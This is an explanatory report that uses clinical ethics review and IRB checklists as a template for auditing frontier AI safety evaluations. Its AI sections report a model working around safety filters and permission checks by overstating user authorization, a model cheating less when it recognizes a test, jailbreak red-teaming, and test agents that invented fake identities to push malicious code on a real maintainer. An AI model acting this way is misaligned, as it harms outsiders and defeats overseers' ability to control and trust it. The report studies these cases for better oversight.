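# Clinical ethics review as a template for auditing AI safety evaluations

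## What are clinical ethics review and AI safety evaluation?

In clinical ethics review, a committee examines a planned study on human beings before it begins, and approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. AI safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model for the harm it can do, tends to do, or will do once someone gets around its safeguards. The most important models for this report are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which developers test before deciding whether to release them. Ethics review goes back to the 1940s and has the force of law in many countries. Safety evaluation of frontier models is largely a product of the 2020s, and developers still do most of it themselves.

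### Where ethics review came from

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was the first widely known code of research ethics. It set out standards for judging the physicians and scientists tried at Nuremberg after the Second World War, who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Later codes, including the Helsinki Declaration of 1964, used it as a model.

The Nuremberg Code alone did not stop abuse. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, had begun recording how untreated syphilis develops. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the study enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free meals, medical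 exams and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study was still running when the Associated Press published the story in 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. An advisory panel then found the study ethically unjustified, partly because it had yielded so little knowledge for the risk to the men, and the government ended it that November.

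In *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*, Fikes traces the National Research Act of 1974 to this scandal. The Act created a national commission of eleven members, including physicians, lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. Congress asked the commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. Its members held a four-day meeting at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center in February 1976, met monthly over nearly four years, and published the Belmont Report in April 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

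The commission chose to write principles because it thought rules conflict and are often hard to apply to complicated cases. Broader principles, it argued, give people a basis for writing and criticizing rules. It also warned that the principles would not settle every particular problem beyond dispute, so anyone who borrows from Belmont gets a framework for argument rather than a procedure that produces answers.

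### The three principles and the board

Respect for persons, the first Belmont principle, requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own choices and to protect those whose capacity to choose is limited. In practice, researchers apply it by obtaining informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Tuskegee researchers did not give their subjects the information they needed to understand the study or freely agree to it.

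Beneficence obliges researchers to do no harm, and to make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can. The commission saw the difficulty in this. Someone has to find out what is harmful, and finding out may expose people to the harm. Its practical answer was a systematic assessment of risks and benefits before the research starts. (AI evaluators face a close relative of this problem, since the most direct way to learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is to let it attempt one.)

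Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission noted that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, the subjects were mostly poor ward patients, while the improved care that resulted went mostly to private patients. The Tuskegee study used disadvantaged rural Black men to investigate a disease that was not confined to them. Justice therefore requires researchers to select subjects for reasons connected to the scientific problem, not because a group is easy to reach or manipulate.

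An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that applies these ideas to a particular study and must approve it before it starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule sets out what IRBs must check.

The board's remit depends on a distinction between research and practice. The commission defines practice as activity that aims only at the well-being of the individual patient, and research as activity that aims to test a hypothesis and add to generalizable knowledge. A surgeon who tries an unusual technique on one patient is not automatically doing research. But the board should review any activity that contains an element of research.

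### What a developer does before a release

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model and the conclusions it drew from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is a fairly typical example of current practice, though long, at more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted.

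Capability tests are meant to find the upper limit of what the model can do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It also tested the model's cyber capabilities and its capacity to automate AI research, among other things.

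In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model as a hostile user would. They may look for a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model past its own restrictions, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether the model obeys them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than 100 experts, that red-teaming has an advantage over a fixed set of questions because red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system. They also warn against being reassured when a red team finds no flaws, because teams with limited access or resources often miss them. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1.

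Tests of safeguards check whether the protections work in ordinary use. They have to count both the harmful requests that get through and the harmless ones that are blocked. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, accepting that they would block some legitimate work.

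Developers also study how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic called these cases rare, at fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Outside evaluators ran some, and their findings contributed to the decision to launch. Publishing such a card was voluntary at first, but laws in California and the European Union now cover parts of the process.

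### Elicitation, evaluation awareness and audit

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the testers' effort to rule out the second explanation. For instance, when Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, so that testers would not mistake refusals for inability.

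*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may say so in its output, or the recognition may be detectable only by inspecting its internal workings. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt indicating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, with a prompt chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it shows that a one-sentence cue can change a safety result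 by a factor of nearly five.

An *audit* is a check of a safety evaluation, or of a developer's safety claims, by someone who did not produce them. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing more generally as systematically and independently gathering and assessing evidence about an organization or its product, and reporting the outcome to those with a stake in it. For example, in 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, audited the report. It received drafts, including an unredacted one, and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

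Developers use the word "audit" more loosely. Anthropic's system cards include an "automated behavioral audit" that the company runs on its own model, which is an evaluation under the definition above. Outside testing is not always an audit either. Before the release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) examined how far the model could automate AI research, mostly by producing new evidence. METR was not paid for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and an auditor in another field would probably be uncomfortable with that.

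### Three decisions

The claim that a model "passed its safety tests" can cover three separate decisions: whether it was right to run the tests, whether to believe the results, and whether the results justify releasing the model.

The decision to run a software test is more than a formality, because the test can put people at risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. To see the models' full ability, they had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents acted against real people and organizations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept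 it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

Evaluators had commonly used such conditions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. It now intends to require a positive justification for internet access each time. An ethics board would ask a researcher for a similar justification, but the changes AISI lists do not include an outside committee with the power to refuse approval in advance.

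A harmless test can still be uninformative. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored high enough on the influence-campaign test to fall in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test no longer seemed able to separate strong models from stronger ones and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. Evaluation awareness gives readers a more general reason to discount results, but they cannot tell by how much. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked a recognition of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far,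 or in which direction, this shifts the model's behavior.

A credible evaluation result is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The decision also depends on the safeguards, who will have access, and how much risk someone is prepared to accept on behalf of everyone else. Two versions of a model with the same underlying abilities can therefore be released on different terms. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer that version to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

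Outsiders can find it hard to follow how a developer gets from evidence to a decision. Anthropic had people with expert knowledge attempt difficult biology tasks with Mythos 5.2, and in one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. But graders gave none of the resulting reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what score would have led to the opposite one. Bengio and colleagues found that the gap was general, with no established mechanism as of February 2026 for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

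Medicine divides these decisions among different bodies. An IRB makes the first, whether a study may go ahead. Its review also bears on the second, because the commission wanted reviewers to begin by asking whether the presuppositions of the research are valid, and a study whose design cannot answer the research question exposes people to risk for nothing. But the board does this before any data exist, and it does not certify the findings afterwards. IRBs have no part in the third decision, because they do not approve products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the trial results and decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Anyone who wants "an IRB for AI" to stop dangerous releases is therefore asking for something that IRBs do not do in medicine.

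The question is how much of the structure of clinical ethics review can be used to audit safety evaluations of frontier models, and whether any of it can help with decisions about releasing them. The human subject and informed consent are likely to be the hardest parts to carry over, since many safety evaluations have no participant to ask for consent.

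## How does an ethics board turn principles into questions?

A reviewer cannot check a study directly against "beneficence" because the word doesn't specify what to look for in a protocol, the document that sets out a study's purpose and procedures. The US system made the principles usable in review in three steps. The national commission tied each Belmont principle to a practical requirement, federal regulators wrote criteria for approval, and individual boards turned those criteria into worksheets.

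### From principle to worksheet

The commission took the first step in the last part of the Belmont Report, where it paired the three principles with informed consent, risk-benefit assessment and fair selection of subjects. The pairing is looser than strict deduction, since the commission wrote only that consent derives "primarily" from respect for persons and that risk assessment has a close relation to beneficence.

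The second step is section 46.111 of the Common Rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It lists seven criteria for an ordinary review, and the board must find that a study meets all of them, so excellent science cannot make up for a bad consent process. The section also requires additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners.

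Boards take the third step themselves. The University of Washington's *Criteria for Approval* divides the criteria into ten tick-box items, mostly in the regulation's own words. Liwag's (2025) *IRB Reviewer Summary & Checklist for eProtocol Submissions* goes further and gives reviewers at Chaminade University yes-or-no questions. The table shows all the steps, with questions adapted from Liwag's form.

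| Belmont principle | Application | Criterion in 45 CFR 46.111(a) | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Assessment of risks and benefits | (1) The study minimizes risks, through sound design and, where appropriate, procedures that subjects are undergoing anyway | Have the researchers taken steps to minimize risks? |
| Beneficence | Assessment of risks and benefits | (2) Risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
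| Justice | Selection of subjects | (3) Selection is equitable | Are the rules for including and excluding people clear and reasonable? |
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | (4) Researchers will seek consent from each subject or a legal representative, to the extent required | Is the consent process clear, and can participants understand it? |
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | (5) Researchers will document consent, unless the board properly waives this | Does the consent form contain every required element? |
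| Beneficence | Assessment of risks and benefits | (6) Where appropriate, researchers will monitor the data to keep subjects safe | Is there a data and safety monitoring plan? |
| Respect for persons | No separate application | (7) Where appropriate, the study protects privacy and confidentiality | Does the application explain how researchers will store the data and keep it confidential? |

The regulation does not assign its criteria to principles, so the first column involves some judgment. Confidentiality fits its principle least closely. The National Academies note that the Belmont Report does not mention it explicitly, although the principles support it.

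The history is also more complicated than the table shows. HHS's predecessor issued guidelines for research on people in 1971 and made them federal regulations in 1974, five years before the Belmont Report came out. Federal rules already required the expected benefits to outweigh the risks to subjects. So the commission was partly explaining existing rules and giving people grounds for revising them.

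Some content is lost when criteria become questions on a form. The sixth criterion requires *adequate* monitoring, but the question on Liwag's form is only whether a plan exists, so a reviewer could truthfully answer yes about a poor plan. Huron's *Criteria for Approval* (2024), a consulting firm's worksheet, addresses this with a note that the board should consider who will monitor the data, how often, how they will analyze it, and what they will do if particular events occur. Forms can also add content. Liwag's includes questions about conflicts of interest and the researchers' training, which are not among the seven criteria.

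Both the Washington and the Huron worksheets carry a notice that reviewers need not fill them in or keep them. They are memory aids, and the board still has to judge each item itself. Similarly, under the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2025), reviewers learn the criteria during orientation and have checklists to refer to afterwards.

### The order of the risk assessment

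The commission set an order for assessing risks and benefits, starting with whether the study's assumptions are valid. A drug trial might assume that earlier laboratory results give some reason to expect the drug to work, or that the planned measurements track something patients care about.

Reviewers then distinguish the nature, probability and magnitude of the possible harms as clearly as they can. The commission wanted this because people use phrases like "small risk" to mean either an unlikely harm or a mild one. A 50% chance of a headache and a one in 100,000 chance of death could both be called small risks. Reviewers should also know how the researchers arrived at their estimates, and compare those estimates with known facts or other studies.

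The board next asks whether the study needs human subjects at all and, if it does, whether a different procedure would expose them to less risk. Subjects should face only the risks that the research objective requires. For a study that could seriously impair its subjects, the commission wanted boards to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to those subjects.

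The order matters because reviewers cannot judge which risks are necessary to reach an objective until they know that the study can reach it. A reviewer who starts with the size of the risk may approve a study that poses little risk but has no value.

The commission expected quantitative techniques for weighing risks and benefits to be available only rarely, and it acknowledged that "balancing" them is a metaphor. It set one absolute limit by saying that brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified. Within that limit, the effects on subjects normally carry special weight, but benefits to other people alone can sometimes justify the risks, as long as researchers protect the subjects' rights.

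### Why an invalid study is unethical

The Common Rule has no separate criterion for scientific validity, but its first two criteria address it indirectly. The first requires procedures consistent with sound research design, and the second counts only knowledge that the study can reasonably be expected to produce. The University of Miami's *Scientific or Scholarly Review* (2021) explicitly requires scientific reviewers to be able to confirm, among other things, that the research is likely to answer its question and that there is no safer way to answer it.

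*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) made validity a separate requirement. The three bioethicists, then at the US National Institutes of Health, thought existing codes had gaps because each responded to particular events. The Nuremberg Code, for instance, does not mention fair selection of subjects or independent review.

"What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?" (Emanuel et al., 2000) proposes seven requirements, in the order they arise during a study. The question must be worth answering (*value*), and the methods must be able to answer it (*validity*). Researchers must select subjects fairly, and the study must have a favorable ratio of benefits to risks. People with no stake in the research must review it (*independent review*). Subjects must give informed consent. Finally, researchers must continue to respect subjects after approaching them, for example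 by letting them withdraw and telling them what the study found.

Emanuel and colleagues class independent review and consent as procedures, so something else could sometimes serve the same purpose. For example, researchers may test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients without consent, under strict conditions. The other five requirements are substantive, and a study that violates any of them is unethical.

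They give two reasons for including validity. The first is to avoid exploitation. Research puts some people at risk for the good of others, and the knowledge those others gain justifies the risk. If a study cannot produce knowledge, nothing justifies even a very small risk, such as a bruise from a needle. The second is to avoid waste, since an invalid study uses money and effort that could have gone to something useful.

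This makes sample size an ethical matter, because a study with too few subjects cannot reliably answer its question. Emanuel and colleagues reject the defense that someone might later combine its data with other studies' data, because the ethics of a study cannot depend on research nobody has done yet. They also advise reviewers to consider whether the researchers could repair bad methods before turning down a good question because of them.

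Emanuel and colleagues give the example of trials that gave cancer patients on chemotherapy either a new anti-nausea drug or a placebo. Effective drugs already existed, although they did not always work and had significant side effects. Doctors therefore needed to know whether the new drugs were better than the old ones, not whether they were better than nothing, and Emanuel and colleagues conclude that the trials failed the requirement of value. Some researchers argue that comparing two active drugs is scientifically harder than comparing one with a placebo, but such comparisons are common in cancer research, so the difficulty does not seem to justify using a placebo.

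Only part of this argument carries over directly to AI. The argument from waste applies to any safety evaluation. The argument from exploitation applies only when someone is at risk, and many evaluations have no participants, although AISI's agents showed that outsiders can be exposed. An invalid safety evaluation can also cause a separate harm if a developer relies on a falsely reassuring result when deciding to release a model.

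### A hypothetical trial

Suppose that researchers want to test a new painkiller on 200 adults after knee surgery. This trial and all its numbers are hypothetical. Half of the patients would take the new drug for two weeks and half would take the standard one, and all would rate their pain from 0 to 100. A board might take the trial through the seven criteria like this:

1. *Minimizing risk.* Every patient gets an active drug, and anyone in severe pain can ask for more relief. Where possible, the researchers use blood samples that the hospital takes anyway. They want to detect a difference of 10 points between the groups, and they expect a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 98 patients. The planned 100 is enough. Passed.
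2. *Reasonable risk.* The new drug can cause nausea, and in earlier trials about one patient in 50 showed signs of liver strain. Against this, patients may get better pain relief, and surgeons will learn which drug to prefer. The board does not count payments to patients as a benefit, and it ignores long-range effects such as a change in national prescribing policy. Passed, provided that someone catches liver problems early.
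3. *Equitable selection.* The researchers recruit at a public and a private hospital, and exclude people with liver disease because the drug would be more dangerous for them. Recruiting only at the public hospital, because its patients are easier to sign up, would be a reason to fail the trial. Passed.
4. *Consent.* A researcher explains the trial a week before surgery, which leaves time for questions and second thoughts. Passed.
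5. *Documentation of consent.* Each patient signs a form and keeps a copy. Passed.
6. *Monitoring.* The researchers will test patients' blood for liver damage, but they plan to analyze the results only after the last patient has finished. A patient with a failing liver could go on taking the drug. Failed.
7. *Privacy and confidentiality.* UAMS distinguishes these by saying that privacy concerns people and confidentiality concerns data. The researchers interview patients in a private room and store their records under code numbers. Passed.

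Even with six passes out of seven, the board would require a change to the monitoring plan before the trial could start. For example, a physician outside the research team could check each blood result within a day and take patients off the drug if their liver enzymes rose above three times the normal limit. If five patients reached that level, the researchers would stop enrolling people and report to the board. The trial already had a monitoring plan, so a reviewer who checked only whether one existed might have missed that it was inadequate.

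A trial with 40 patients instead of 200 would expose far fewer people to the risk of liver damage, but it would not necessarily be more ethical. The researchers would miss a true 10-point difference about three times in four, so the 40 patients would probably have taken that risk for an inconclusive result.

### Can principles settle a conflict?

The painkiller trial is an easy case because the board can fix the problem without giving up anything important. In 1990, the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that principles are of little use in harder cases. They were criticizing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, the same year as the Belmont Report. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence and justice. Most of the objection also applies to the Belmont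 Report, which has three principles because it includes avoiding harm under beneficence.

Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, reconstructs Clouser and Gert's argument. In a moral theory such as utilitarianism, a principle is shorthand for the whole theory, so someone unsure how to apply the principle can consult the theory. But Beauchamp and Childress drew on several incompatible theories without adopting the theories themselves, so their readers have no theory to consult. Their principles are then only a list of things to think about, with no ranking or impartial procedure for choosing between two that conflict. Clouser and Gert concluded that such principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

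Beauchamp and Childress concede much of this. They accept that principles alone amount to little more than a classification scheme, but they reply that nobody uses them alone. People *specify* a principle by narrowing its scope and adding detail about the circumstances until it becomes a rule that can guide action, and they revise the rule as they meet new cases. A principle also doesn't have to be absolute to have force. Beauchamp describes principles as firm obligations that a person may set aside only when they conflict with another obligation that is not itself overridden.

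Research on children shows how principles become questions, and how some of those questions stay open. The commission considered studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer no direct benefit to the participating children. Some people thought such research inadmissible. Others replied that a ban would rule out much research that could help children in the future. The commission described this as a conflict within beneficence and did not resolve it. It had warned that the principles could not settle every problem beyond dispute.

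Federal regulators settled the question, at least for boards. A separate part of the regulations lets a board approve some of these studies of children if they are likely to yield generalizable knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. The regulations also cover parents' permission and the children's own agreement. These rules give a reviewer something definite to check, which supports Beauchamp and Childress. Yet the principle of beneficence did not require that particular compromise. Other regulators could have drawn the line elsewhere and appealed to the same principle, which supports Clouser and Gert.

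Annoni similarly concludes that specification explains how principles acquire content, but not what makes one specification legitimate and another self-serving. Gert's alternative is to describe a case in terms that everyone can understand, and then ask what would happen if everyone knew that such conduct was allowed. This does more than specification to exclude private interests. But if impartial people still disagree, the conduct counts as controversial, and a board still has to vote on the study. Annoni also thinks that Gert and his co-authors expect too much from general morality, because doctors have duties that come with their role.

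It therefore matters a great deal to a board who writes the specifications. Annoni gives the example of the World Medical Association's code of ethics. Doctors drafted and approved it for themselves, so it may reflect their interests while sounding neutral. The same objection applies to AI developers who set the risk thresholds for their own models.

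## Does ethics review by checklist protect people?

Nobody knows how much harm ethics boards prevent. Researchers had published about 200 empirical studies of ethics review by 2014, but very few covered what happened to research participants. The evidence on surgical checklists is better, though the two best-known studies had quite different results.

### What researchers have measured

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American review boards. The studies covered topics such as the boards' membership, procedures and decisions, and how much boards differed. Abbott and Grady found no study that measured how well boards protected participants, and suggested collecting data on the risks participants actually experience.

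A broader search had similar results. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covered 198 English-language studies from any country. Of these, 53% examined boards' structures and procedures, 31% examined variation between boards, and 28% examined how long review took. Only four studies (2%) specifically explored the views of research participants. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of ethics review, randomized or otherwise.

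Lidz and colleagues documented what 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions discussed in 104 protocol reviews. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk. The panels rarely discussed data monitoring, the criterion that the hypothetical painkiller trial failed. A panel may have considered some of these points without discussing them, so the figures probably overstate the neglect. Still, it's hard to see how a panel can find that a study meets a criterion if nobody mentions it.

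The US government does not know whether the boards work either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programs for Congress. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither of the two responsible agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had assessed how well review protects people. Federal bodies and others had been recommending such an assessment since the late 1990s.

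When FDA and OHRP inspect boards, they mainly check whether the boards follow the regulations. The United States has about 2,300 boards. From 2010 to 2021, FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP averaged seven. Only 4% of FDA's inspections led to its most serious classification. When FDA sent warning letters or imposed restrictions, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP also found more substantive failures, such as boards approving research without enough information about the risks.

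In 2009, GAO reported on an undercover test in which its investigators invented a medical device and sent a protocol for testing it to three independent boards, one of which approved it. Good minutes would not have helped much in this case. This was a rare direct test of whether a board would stop a study that it should stop, though three boards are too few to show how common such failures are.

In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to examine ways of measuring the effectiveness of ethics review, and adopt them as appropriate. That October, HHS's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), suggested using existing standards and inspections, developing new tools and funding research on the best methods. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after further meetings, although HHS had adopted no new approach.

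### Why harm prevented is hard to measure

Delay is easy to measure because a board's files contain the dates. Disagreement between boards is also fairly easy to measure, since researchers who run a study at several hospitals often receive more than one decision on the same protocol. Measuring the harm a board prevented would require knowing what would have happened if it had approved the study unchanged.

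It is hard to test whether review prevents harm by comparing reviewed studies with unreviewed ones, because the law requires review of most research on people. The comparison would also need to be very large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one participant in 1,000 would suffer a serious avoidable injury without review, and that review halves this rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000 participants. By comparison, GAO cites an FDA figure of just over 38,000 participants in the trials behind all 50 novel therapies that FDA's drug center approved in 2021. The real requirement would be larger than 47,000 per group, because boards review whole studies and participants in the same study share many of the same risks.

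Researchers could instead count injuries in the studies each board reviews. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, which are unfavorable medical occurrences during research. OHRP officials thought it might allow comparisons between boards. The agencies dropped the idea after many commenters objected that data from varied studies would not support general conclusions. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it is. Sponsors, institutions and research staff also protect participants, so a low injury rate does not show how much the board contributed.

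There is also no agreed standard for a correct review. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of 10 instruments for rating boards, but GAO found no validated measure of how well a board protects people. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could extract key information from research protocols, but they could not compare its output with published board reviews because nobody had validated those reviews as correct.

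Even after an investigation, it can be unclear whether a board made a mistake. OHRP began compliance action over a trial that compared oxygen levels in premature babies, because the consent documents had not described all the "reasonably foreseeable risks". It put the action on hold while it defined that phrase. It published draft guidance in 2014 and was still finalizing it in January 2023.

Ethics review can get in the way of this research too. Nicholls and colleagues mention a team that wanted to follow up on studies with ethical approval. The team had trouble getting its own approval because it wasn't asking the original researchers for consent to look at their applications.

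### One protocol, twelve committees

The study in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* was unusually well designed to measure disagreement between committees. England's Health Research Authority helped the researchers submit an identical application to 12 committees, whose members did not know that others were reviewing it. The proposed trial would compare two widely used blood transfusion practices in premature babies. Its most controversial feature was opt-out consent, under which babies would be enrolled unless their parents objected.

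After the researchers answered the committees' questions, nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three considered the opt-out process invalid. Either nine committees approved a trial without valid consent, or three blocked a useful comparison of standard treatments. The experiment cannot show which, but it shows that the outcome depended partly on which committee received the application. The researchers had deliberately included unusual features, so committees would probably agree more often on a routine trial.

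Disagreement also occurs outside such experiments. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes an observational study of the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In three countries, some centers received approval and others did not, and one country let none of its citizens take part. If the nine countries that took more than a month to approve the study had been as quick as the others, it would have gained 74 country- or institution-months of recruitment in its first two years.

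Checklists and standard procedures can reduce this variation. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* describes administrators using them to help committees treat common issues alike. But it argues that new research raises more abstract ethical problems, which committees cannot avoid. Opt-out consent seems a good example. A form could remind every committee to examine it, but each committee would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

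### Do checklists work in surgery?

Surgery is a better test of checklists because hospitals already record patients' deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks that any necessary antibiotics have been given.

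*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison after Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists.

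| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in rich and poor countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (adjusted) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (adjusted) |

Both falls in the first study were statistically significant, unlike those in Ontario. The Ontario estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. This rules out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw, at least in Ontario over that period, but not a modest, worthwhile benefit.

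One explanation is that Ontario's teams filled in the checklist without really using it, as Lucian Leape, a physician and patient safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone stopping to listen. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, local teams introduced the checklist and trained staff, and the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps the researchers measured rose from 34% to 57%. Urbach and colleagues had no comparable measure, and they counted results for only three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, which may be too short for habits to change.

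The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could explain part of the change, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were collecting data. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the first study, the fall in deaths was clear only at the four lower-income sites, where the death rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%.

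A randomized study makes the checklist hard to dismiss altogether. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced it to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The three studies together don't show exactly how much each explanation matters, but poor use in Ontario and some exaggeration in the first study both seem likely.

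Even the favorable results apply only partly to ethics review. Much of the surgical checklist consists of steps already known to help, such as giving antibiotics at the right time, and a colleague can see at once whether they have been done. An ethics board's form requires reviewers to judge whether risks are reasonable, and they can remember to consider that question but still answer it wrongly.

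### Is there too much review?

Critics say that boards delay useful research and spend much of their effort on paperwork. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) describe ethics review as slow and unpredictable, which can impede valuable research without necessarily protecting participants any better. They don't blame boards for all of this, since many boards lack staff, and researchers submit incomplete applications and answer queries slowly.

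In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe seeking approval for one observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Approval took between 52 and 798 days per site, with a median of 286, and the process took about 4,680 hours of staff time. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, but only 12% asked for any procedural or substantive change. Most resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent document.

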